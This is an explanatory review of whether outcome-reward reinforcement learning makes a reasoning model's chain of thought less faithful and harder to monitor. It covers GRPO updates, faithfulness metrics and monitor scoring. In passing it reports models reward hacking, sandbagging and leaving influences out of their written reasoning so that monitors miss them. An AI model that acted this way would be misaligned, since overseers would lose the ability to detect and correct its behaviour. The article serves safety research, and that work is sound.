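# How much outcome-reward training can supervised reasoning take before it stops being faithful?

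## What are outcome reward, process supervision and faithful reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers often train such a model in two stages. The first is a form of process supervision, since it gives the model examples of good reasoning steps to imitate. The second uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. Outcome rewards usually improve the answers, but they may also change how the reasoning relates to them. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness matters to AI companies because they read chains of thought to catch their models misbehaving.

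### How developers make a reasoning model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, determine the probabilities, and all training consists of adjusting these parameters.

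Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, adjusting its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) started from a base version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained. A base model can continue a text, but it has no settled habit of answering questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token training to a much smaller set of chosen examples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 776,000 examples, each pairing a mathematics problem in English or Chinese with a worked solution. The model learns to imitate every line of the solution, including the lines before the answer.

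In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating text. Something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When a program does the scoring, by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026), RLVR has become a standard part of model training.

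*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents a pipeline of this kind. For its first experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For R1 itself, the company therefore began with thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. Real recipes more often approximate a pure outcome reward than use one, and even R1-Zero earned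 some reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

### One training step, worked through

A small problem illustrates DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Pencils come in boxes of 12. Mira buys 3 boxes and gives away 6 pencils. How many does she have left? Suppose the model makes four attempts.

| Attempt | Written steps | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage | Step labels |
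|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30 | 30 | 1 | +1 | right, right |
| B | 3 × 12 = 35; 35 − 6 = 30 | 30 | 1 | +1 | wrong, wrong |
| C | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 6 = 28 | 28 | 0 | −1 | right, wrong |
| D | 3 + 12 = 15; 15 − 6 = 9 | 9 | 0 | −1 | wrong, wrong |

The outcome reward is 1 for the answer 30 and 0 for anything else. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the attempt did than its group:

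advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Here the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each failed attempt gets −1. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If only one of the four attempts had succeeded, it would have received about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58.

For every token of every attempt, the training algorithm then computes which small change in the parameters would make that token more probable, given the text before it, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the advantage. Tokens in A and B become more probable, and tokens in C and D become less probable. The algorithm limits the change in two ways. It caps how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. In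 the R1-Zero run, the drift penalty was light, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model near its starting point for long.

*DeepSeekMath* describes outcome-supervised GRPO, in which every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, but the update still changes how probable each reasoning step is. Attempt B contains two slips that cancel out, and training makes both more probable. It also makes the correct multiplication at the start of attempt C less probable. Over many questions this partly evens out, because correct multiplication leads to right answers more often than incorrect multiplication does. But the method doesn't assign credit to individual steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this limitation and also notes that when every attempt in a group earns the same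 reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

A step-level reward would score the four attempts differently. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from the mistake onwards counted as incorrect. The last column of the table follows this rule. A process reward model learns to give such marks itself. The step-level version of GRPO standardises all the step scores in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the standardised scores for its own step and the later ones. If each right step scores 1 and each wrong one 0, C's correct multiplication now gets +0.52 and its failed subtraction gets −0.77. B reaches the right answer through faulty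 working, and its first line gets −1.55 and its second −0.77.

Attempts like B occur in practice. Uesato and colleagues defined a separate measure for them, trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. Lightman and colleagues warned that automatically checking final answers misgrades such solutions as good.

### Valid, faithful, legible and monitorable reasoning

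The step labels in the table concern whether the written lines are correct. They carry no information about whether the model used those lines to get its answer. Discussions of chains of thought often run together four properties that can come apart:

- The steps are *valid* if each one is correct and follows from the question and the steps before it.
- The reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.
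- It is *legible* if a reader can follow it.
- It is *monitorable* if an observer can use it to predict or detect something about the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model can solve the pencil problem without any working but writes out attempt A anyway. Every line is valid, but the model would have answered 30 whatever it wrote. Yu and colleagues call such reasoning verifiable but not causally important. They also describe the reverse, where the answer depends heavily on reasoning too vague for anyone else to check. If a model reached 30 through the two errors in attempt B, its chain of thought would be faithful even though the arithmetic is invalid.

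Legibility depends on both the text and its reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 to 4. Confused reasoning that makes wrong turns can still score 4 if a person can follow it, while reasoning written entirely in a language other than the user's scores 0. If a model answered an English speaker's question by reasoning in flawless Chinese, that reasoning would score 0 even though it might be valid and faithful, and a monitoring program that can process Chinese might check it just as well. The Google DeepMind team deliberately excluded faithfulness from its scores. Researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to measure it directly.

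A medical experiment gives the clearest case of readable reasoning that a monitor can't rely on. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose patients from written records and compared the answers with and without particular details. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without writing any reasoning, which rules out that it had already reached the answer before it began writing. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the chains of thought almost never mentioned either. Faithfulness therefore involves both whether the written reasoning helps produce the answer, as it did here, and whether it leaves out other influences, as it also did here.

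A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a DeepSeek model computer code to check for security flaws. In one case, its reasoning was that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in C, would make a length-measuring function underestimate the memory required and so cause an overflow. This reasoning is legible but wrong, because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the measuring function. A jury of three OpenAI models unanimously accepted it, even though they had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. A human expert rejected it. Across 59 test cases, the jury matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%.

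The same researchers found some evidence that the reasoning affected the DeepSeek model's answers. Suppressing an internal signal linked to one reasoning step changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing randomly chosen signals changed 5 to 11. This is suggestive at best, but the jury's failure does not prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues added hints that an authority favoured a certain answer. A monitor correctly separated the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer from those where it had not, but a simple rule that used only the final answer did just as well. The monitor's success is therefore no evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

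### Why developers want to keep reasoning readable

AI systems now carry out long tasks with little human attention, and reviewing all their work by hand is impractical. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced model typically reviews another model's actions and the reasoning text that model uses to plan them. When a model cheats or sabotages a task, this text often contains explicit statements of what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes phrases such as "Let's hack".

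The standard statement of why this matters is a July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK institute and several research groups. They called the ability to monitor reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. Their argument starts with the transformer, the design behind nearly all advanced language models. A transformer computes each token in a fixed number of layers, running from first to last. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text. Because pretraining consists largely of human language, models tend to use that text roughly as people do. Korbak and colleagues add a weaker reason, that models often think out loud even when they don't need to. They also caution that, although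 some reasoning must appear in the text for hard tasks, the incriminating part may not.

The paper argues that outcome rewards could help keep a model's reasoning revealing but could also make it harder to read. If the reward does not depend on the chain of thought, the model is under no direct pressure to make its reasoning look good, and an intention to misbehave may stay visible there after training has removed every sign of it from the answers. But the reward also gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning readable, so the text could drift away from ordinary language as developers scale up the training. The paper lists three other threats: developers may train the reasoning text directly, training on the answers may also change the reasoning, and new designs may let models reason at length without writing anything.

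Process supervision could teach a model to reason more safely, but it could also teach the model to write reasoning that scores well. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, similarly says that process supervision might be worth using even if it makes monitoring harder.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) records that OpenAI has since reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It also records that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than earlier models. Outcome training may not be the main cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces warning signs to pretraining, architecture and model-generated training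 data as well as to reinforcement learning.

### The exact question

Korbak and colleagues left open what "kinds and amounts" of training pressure a model can take before its reasoning becomes significantly harder to monitor. To study this for outcome rewards, researchers can start with a model whose reasoning has had process supervision and apply outcome-reward training in measured amounts, the dose. At successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model), they can measure how faithful, legible or monitorable the reasoning is, and the change is the response. The questions are how the response varies with the dose and whether there is an amount of training below which the loss is negligible.

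"Process-supervised" has two meanings here, and an answer for one may not hold for the other. It can mean that the model learned to imitate written reasoning, as in supervised fine-tuning, which Uesato and colleagues count as a process-based method. It can also mean that people or a process reward model scored the individual steps. Imitation normally ends before outcome training begins, so the question is how long its effects last. Step scoring can continue during outcome training, in which case both affect the same text at once.

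Asking how much outcome training the reasoning can take assumes that the damage to faithfulness grows with the amount of training. The damage might instead appear early and level off, or depend almost entirely on what the reward favours, and on some tasks faithfulness might improve. This matters for one of the position paper's suggestions, that developers who find monitorability degrading during training might go back to an earlier checkpoint. That helps only if the decline is gradual enough, and measured often enough, for a good checkpoint to exist.

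## How are the amount of training and the loss of faithfulness measured?

There is no standard unit for either the amount of outcome training or the loss of faithfulness. Researchers measure faithfulness in four main ways. They plant a hint and check whether the chain of thought mentions it, cut or edit the chain to see whether the answer changes, have a second model try to recover the answer from the chain, or have a monitor use it to predict the model's behaviour. The same chain can score well by one method and badly by another.

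### Planting a hint

A hint test begins with a multiple-choice question that the model has already answered. The researcher asks it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Zaman and Srivastava (2025) set out the usual protocol in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a paper that criticises the conclusions people draw from it. They pick the hinted option at random from those the model did not choose. If the model keeps its answer or moves to some other option, they drop the case. If it switches to the hinted option, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it:

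hint faithfulness = switched answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switched answers

Zaman and Srivastava also used hints that were not opinions. They either put the answer in a line of metadata, or showed the model worked examples in which black squares marked the correct option and then marked the answer the same way.

The method is useful because the researcher knows one thing that influenced the answer, which is rarely true of a model's ordinary work. But it tests only whether the chain of thought mentions that one influence. A chain of thought could mention the professor and leave out everything else that mattered, or describe the rest of the reasoning accurately without mentioning the professor.

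### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Much of the later work builds on tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in 2023 in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 chains of thought per question, and interfered with the chains in four ways:

- They stopped the chain after each sentence and made the model answer at once.
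- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model write the rest, in case the benefit came from information hidden in the exact phrasing.
- They replaced the chain with rows of dots, in case the model benefited only from the extra computation that extra tokens allow.

The dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording made little difference, so the benefit seemed to come from the content of the reasoning. For the first two tests, the researchers plotted how often the model still gave its original answer against how much of the chain it had, and measured the area above the curve. An area of zero means the interference never changed the answer. With early stopping, the area was 0.02 for easy school science questions and 0.44 for algebra word problems, where the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

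Yu and colleagues turned the early-stopping test into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), which uses the model's probabilities as well as its choices. Take a chain of T tokens. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer if it must answer after the first k tokens, so that p_T is the probability with the whole chain. Then

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

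JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the final answer or anything else, which gives

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. A CIR near zero means the model would have given nearly the same answer wherever the researcher cut the chain.

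Reasoning with a low score can still be faithful, because a model might settle on an answer immediately and then write down its real reasons. Lanham and colleagues make this point about post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is already certain. Reasoning can also be unfaithful despite a high score. In the medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues, the models needed their written reasoning and still left out the patient's sex.

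Scores of this kind also depend on how hard the task is for the model. Lanham and colleagues found that smaller models often relied on their reasoning more than larger ones did, and that models relied on it less for easier sums. So if outcome training teaches a model to do a task without written reasoning, its CIR will fall even if the model isn't concealing anything. A monitor loses information whether the model no longer needs the written reasoning or is hiding its real reasoning, but only the second would be a sign of deception.

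### Recovering the answer from the reasoning

The third method tests whether the written reasoning is enough to lead someone else to the answer. For their Sufficiency of Reasoning score (SR), Yu and colleagues first delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain. A second model, the verifier, then works out an answer twice, once from the question and the edited chain and once from the edited chain alone:

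SR = 1 if the verifier's two answers match, and 0 if they differ

A model's score is the average over many questions. Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because the two answers can match even when the chain lacks some of the steps. A chain could also score well by repeating the question, so they made a stricter version that also removes restatements of the question. The choice of verifier mattered little. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini, the changes in SR over training had a correlation of 0.97 with those measured originally.

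Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind pair their legibility scale with a related score called coverage. A language model rates from 0 to 4 whether the chain contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the answer. A chain in the wrong language can still get 4 for coverage. They rate only correct answers to hard questions, because a model may not need its reasoning for easy questions and may be confused when it gets hard ones wrong.

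Averaging only over the questions a model gets right makes sense for comparing finished models, but it complicates a study of training. That set of questions changes from one checkpoint to the next, so the average can move even if the reasoning on each question stays the same. The five reasoning models tested also all averaged at least 95% of the maximum for coverage, which leaves little room for higher scores.

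### One chain of thought, two verdicts

Suppose Mira buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 6 and shares the rest equally among 5 friends. One of them, Ana, already had 4 pencils. How many does Ana have now? A larger and a smaller model both write the same four steps:

3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30; 30 ÷ 5 = 6; 6 + 4 = 10

The larger model can nearly do the whole problem without writing anything, while the smaller one needs every step. The table uses invented probabilities and, for simplicity, cuts the chain after each step instead of after each token.

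| Steps kept | Larger model: chance of answering 10 | JS from full chain | Smaller model: chance of answering 10 | JS from full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.719 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.572 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| **CIR (average)** | | **0.001** | | **0.41** |

By CIR, the larger model's reasoning is almost irrelevant to its answer, while the smaller model's is important. SR is 1 for both, because a verifier can work out "6 + 4" with or without the question. If the larger model had switched its answer to 10 because of a hint it never mentioned, SR would still be 1, but the same text would be unfaithful by a hint test.

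The opposite combination is also possible. If the smaller model had written only "count the pencils, subtract the gift, share out the rest, add Ana's own" and its probabilities had risen in the same way, its CIR would still be 0.41. But a verifier without the question would have no numbers to calculate with, so SR would be 0.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) explains why such splits occur by separating three properties that faithful reasoning needs. The chain is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the question adds no information about the answer once the chain is known, and necessary if changing the chain changes the answer. A chain can have some of these properties without the others. CIR is closest to a test of necessity, and SR to a test of completeness.

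They also found a problem with their scores that used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare a model's answers with and without access to the chain. In a check on two models, the KL-based measure of necessity ranked them in the wrong order. A related KL score rose and fell with the model's certainty about its answer. Training often makes a model more certain, so such a score could change at later checkpoints for that reason alone. Scores based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text, performed better. The check was modest, though, because it compared only two models and used a hint test to decide which was more faithful.

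### Scoring a monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests whether a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, rather than measuring faithfulness. Its follow-up, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), argues that a monitor doesn't need complete faithfulness. For example, a model doing long multiplication might not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the working.

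Their score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. Their product is g-mean², which is 0.25 for a monitor that guesses at random. Unlike more familiar scores such as F1, g-mean² does not depend on how common the behaviour is, which is useful because that can change a great deal during training. A monitor that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of case always gets a g-mean² of 0.98, but its F1 score would be 0.99 if half the cases were misbehaviour and about 0.66 if 1% were.

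To calculate either rate, the researchers must know what the model did. On an impossible coding task, a model that passes the tests must have cheated. For some mathematics and physics problems, experts listed every solution method they could find, and the monitor checks whether the reasoning behind a correct answer contains one of these methods. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model used none of them, so the researchers set the true negative rate to 1 for these problems.

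Hints are harder, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Let X = 1 if the hint is present, Y = 1 if the model gives the hinted answer, and Z = 1 if the monitor reports that the hint influenced the model. Guan and colleagues estimate the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused:

R = [P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)] ÷ P(Y=1 | X=1)

The monitor gets full marks for true positives if it flags at least that share, and proportionally less if it flags fewer:

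corrected true positive rate = P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) ÷ R, up to a maximum of 1

g-mean² = corrected true positive rate × √(true negative rate with the hint × true negative rate without it)

In their example, a model without a hint guesses among four options, so it picks the one the hint would point to 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that option 85% of the time. R is (0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.85, or about 0.71. If a monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers, its corrected true positive rate is 0.60 ÷ 0.71 = 0.85. If its true negative rates are 0.90 with the hint and 0.95 without, its g-mean² is 0.79.

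The correction can overstate the monitor's performance. In this example the hint caused 94% of the hinted answers (0.80 ÷ 0.85), so a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get the maximum score. This error shrinks to zero as the model's rate of choosing the hinted answer without a hint approaches zero, so Guan and colleagues recommend tasks where that rate is low.

Another weakness of testing with hints is that a monitor can succeed just by matching the hint in the question to a mention of it in the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, changed the training reward instead. They trained one copy of a model on the intended reward and another on a misspecified one, then gave both the same questions. They report the corrected g-mean² for how well the monitor identifies whether each output is a reward hack, and a second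 g-mean² for how well it identifies which reward the model was trained on. On their coding task, these scores can differ because a solution counts as a hack only if it passes some tests and fails others. If a model sets out to write buggy code and fails every test, a monitor that correctly spots the intention is marked wrong on the first measure but right on the second.

All these scores depend on both the model and the monitor. A better monitor can raise them without any change in the reasoning, so a study that compares checkpoints has to use the same monitor throughout. It also has to compare that monitor with one that reads only the model's actions and answers, because Li and colleagues found that the final answer alone may be enough for the monitor.

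### Three disputes about hint tests

Hint tests measure faithfulness only on questions where the model follows the hint, and training can change how often that happens. For example, on 1,000 hinted questions, an early checkpoint might follow the hint 400 times and mention it in 200 of those cases, while a later checkpoint might follow it 100 times and mention it in 30. Measured faithfulness would fall from 50% to 30%, but the number of cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it would also fall, from 200 to 70. Reporting both figures keeps readers from mistaking the lower percentage for a rise in unmentioned hint use.

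The same kind of selection once produced a false trend at OpenAI. One test gave models a reason to underperform on purpose (sandbag), and monitorability on this test, measured by g-mean², appeared to fall late in a large training run. Guan and colleagues had sampled each question 30 times with the incentive and 30 times without it, and kept every question where the incentive seemed to have some effect. By the later steps the model had almost stopped sandbagging, so most of the remaining effects were chance. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600, too few questions pass this check for them to report a score.

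The second dispute is over how to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 switched answers from 12 models. A list of text patterns classified 74.4% of them as faithful, compared with 82.6% for the same list followed by a panel of three language models, and 69.7% for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The choice of classifier also changed some of the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the panel method and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

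Most of the disagreement was about the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. When the hint was an appeal to someone's opinion, the panel method rated 97.3% of the answers faithful and Claude rated 53.9% faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that supplied the data, describes how this can happen. The panel was told to check whether the hint was "load-bearing", but it judged only the chains that the text patterns had missed, and chains that matched a pattern had already been counted as faithful. The study had no hand-labelled answers to show which method was right.

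Zaman and Srivastava found that their judge agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it detected only 31% of the real ones. Their conclusions held when they repeated their main comparisons on chains that contained no words from the hint.

Young recommends reporting a range of results from several classifiers. A study of training can also use the same classifier for every checkpoint, so that its errors are more likely to cancel out when checkpoints are compared. They won't cancel out if training changes how the model's reasoning refers to hints, for example from relying on the professor's view to mentioning it in passing.

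The third dispute is whether a model that doesn't mention a hint is hiding something. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought is a compressed account and may just be incomplete. They sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For one small model given the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 chains. That alone is weak evidence, because a model that mentioned the hint at random in 10% of its chains would have an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. They reply that random mentions would also have raised the chance for the metadata and black-square hints, where it barely rose. But it would also stay flat if the model almost never mentioned those hints.

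Their other experiment is more convincing. They took a chain that the model had written with the hint present but that did not mention the hint, and attached this chain to the original question without the hint. The chain alone made the hinted answer more likely. A chain can therefore carry part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, so it is not simply a justification written after the model has chosen its answer.

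This is a good reply to the claim that such reasoning is fake, but it is less reassuring for monitoring, because a monitor normally reads one chain and cannot report an influence that the chain omits. It also means that studies of training need to control for how much the model writes. If outcome training makes a model write less, acknowledgements may become rarer even if the model is no more inclined to conceal.

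Davies and Bearman note that developers rely mainly on private evaluations and have no standard methods, so the scores they report are also hard to compare. They want developers to report five indicators, including faithfulness, but would let each developer choose its tests. That leaves room for better methods and makes the indicators harder to game, but the scores would still be hard to compare.

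### Units of dose

The amount of training is easiest to state in steps, where one step is normally one update of the model's parameters. But the number of attempts per update varies. Yu and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions per task, in batches of 128 with eight attempts at each question. Yan and Hewitt used batches of 16, also with eight attempts each, and trained until the reward stopped rising. The totals below assume that Yu and colleagues went through their questions once.

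| Training run | Steps | Attempts per step | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Hewitt, length task | 120 | 128 | 15,360 |
| Yan and Hewitt, coding task | 800 | 128 | 102,400 |
| Yu and colleagues, one task | about 156 | 1,024 | 160,000 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | about 5.3 million |

Yan and Hewitt's coding run had five times as many steps as a run by Yu and colleagues but about a third fewer attempts.

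The same number of attempts would not mean the same amount of training either. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Yan and Hewitt used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They allowed up to 8,192 tokens per attempt, while Yu and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Yu and colleagues also started with models that had never had RLVR, whereas Yan and Hewitt started with released reasoning models that their developers had already trained with reinforcement learning, so their step count leaves out that earlier training.

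Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, accounts for model size and the length of the attempts. It is a natural measure for comparing large runs and estimating their cost. But it also includes operations that teach the model nothing, such as those used on groups of attempts that all receive the same reward.

Another option is to measure how much reward the model has gained. Yu and colleagues compare changes in CIR and SR with the gain in accuracy on each task. Unlike the number of steps or the compute used, this gain reflects how much the model learned. However, it is a result of training, and it depends on the starting accuracy, since a model that begins at 80% can gain at most 20 points. Tasks with large gains may also differ in ways that affect the reasoning directly, for instance if the model can't solve them without working through the steps. Once accuracy levels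 off, this measure stops growing even though training continues.

The KL divergence from the starting model measures how much the model's behaviour has changed:

KL = average over the trained model's outputs of [log P(output | trained model) − log P(output | starting model)]

Suppose that at some point in its reasoning the starting model writes "so" 30% of the time and "but" 70%, and the trained model writes "so" 90% of the time and "but" 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence at that point is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. The total divergence for an output is the sum of the divergences at every point in it.

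KL accounts for differences in batch size and learning rate because it depends only on how the two models behave. But it doesn't distinguish changes that affect faithfulness from changes that don't. A switch from English to Chinese produces a large KL without necessarily making the model less faithful, while a few small changes in what the model discloses may barely raise KL. The KL that training software records can also mislead if developers keep replacing the reference copy, as DeepSeek did, because it then measures divergence from the latest copy rather than from the starting model.

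When only some training episodes put pressure on the property being studied, the relevant amount of training is the number of those episodes. A run of 100,000 episodes in which 0.5% can earn reward by cheating contains 500 of them, while a run of 10,000 in which 20% can do so contains 2,000. Guan and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning three particular topics in its reasoning, and monitorability fell on only one of 13 evaluations. They suspect that the effect was small because those topics seldom came up during training, so the long run contained few episodes in which the penalty could apply.

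## Why would rewarding only the answer change the reasoning?

An outcome reward changes the chain of thought indirectly. GRPO reinforces every token of a successful attempt, useful or not, so it spreads whatever habits tend to accompany right answers. Faithfulness may rise or fall, depending on whether stating reasons openly is one of those habits and how long it remains one.

### Reasoning left over from earlier training

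The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of what a trained model writes resembles a vestigial organ, which evolution left in place after it stopped being useful. Its main example is a loan task that Andy Arditi and colleagues took from a paper by Farquhar and colleagues. A model recommends approving or rejecting each loan application, and training rewards it for following a secret rule, such as approving only Canadians.

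At first the model follows the rule only by chance. Suppose it approves a Canadian after writing that the applicant has a steady job. The update makes both the approval and the remark about the job more likely. In another attempt, the model might write that the applicant is Canadian and should therefore get the loan. That remark makes the rewarded answer more likely, so it is followed by reward more often than the remark about the job and becomes more common.

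Meanwhile, the model is learning to link nationality to approval in the computation that produces the answer, without writing about it. Once it can do this reliably, attempts that mention nationality get no more reward than attempts that mention the job, so the mix of the two stays roughly the same. The post suggests this may be why outcome training in an Anthropic experiment made reasoning slightly more faithful and then stopped helping.

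To test whether the trained model still needed its reasoning, Arditi forced it to answer immediately. With reasoning, 99.5% of its recommendations followed the secret rule. Without reasoning, 73.6% did, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for analysis. Arditi's conclusion that the reasoning was vestigial, and that the unfamiliar format lowered the scores, is too strong. If guessing would score 50%, the model kept only 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing, so the reasoning may still have contributed to its answers. For instance, the model might have learned to write a certain remark only about Canadians and then to base its answer on that remark, a possibility the post also raises.

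The loan task also shows how outcome training can make reasoning less open even when nobody rewards concealment. One secret rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, so a model that mentions income will usually reach the rewarded answer. Another rule was to approve applicants with a negative net income. A model that mentions income will then usually reach the wrong answer, and it does better if it ignores income or gets distracted by the applicant's master's degree. Arditi and colleagues compared several rules and found that training tended to increase mentions of the deciding factor if using it had been associated with right answers before training, and to reduce them if it had been associated with wrong ones.

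A commenter on the post objected that useless text would mostly disappear if developers penalised length. The post's author agreed that it probably would, but said that on a task this simple the model would probably write nothing. A length penalty would also favour packing more reasoning into fewer tokens, in ways a reader might not be able to follow.

### Reasoning that the model cannot do without

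The loan task is easy enough for a model to do without writing out its steps, but the main argument for expecting faithfulness to survive is about tasks that are too hard for that. Korbak and colleagues argued that a transformer has to pass any long chain of dependent steps through its written text. On such tasks, attempts with useful written steps succeed more often than those without, so an outcome reward should strengthen the model's reliance on what it writes.

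This argument is weaker than it seems. It applies only to the steps the model needs for its calculation, and the fact most important for monitoring may not be one of them, as with the patient's sex in the experiment by Bürger and colleagues. The steps also don't have to be in ordinary language, since private shorthand would work just as well for the calculation. And as a model's no-CoT capability grows, it needs written reasoning for fewer tasks. Training may itself cause some of that growth, in which case the argument becomes weaker with more training.

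Korbak and colleagues also argued that unrewarded text isn't directly trained to look innocent. Suppose two attempts at a coding task cheat in the same way, but only one states the plan plainly. Both pass the tests and get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the one that leaves the plan out. This predicts that cheating will spread under a reward that cheating can earn, while the share of cheating attempts that state the plan stays about the same. The prediction could fail if training on the outputs also changes how the model writes its reasoning.

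### An equation for how habits spread

These arguments are qualitative, and each sounds reasonable alone. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be any property of a model's behaviour, such as stating the real reason for an answer. The team tested TSD across several reinforcement learning pipelines.

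A month earlier, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, had separately derived an equation for how traits change in training, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. Give every possible output a score s for how strongly it shows the trait, and let T be the model's average score. Let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then the change in the average is

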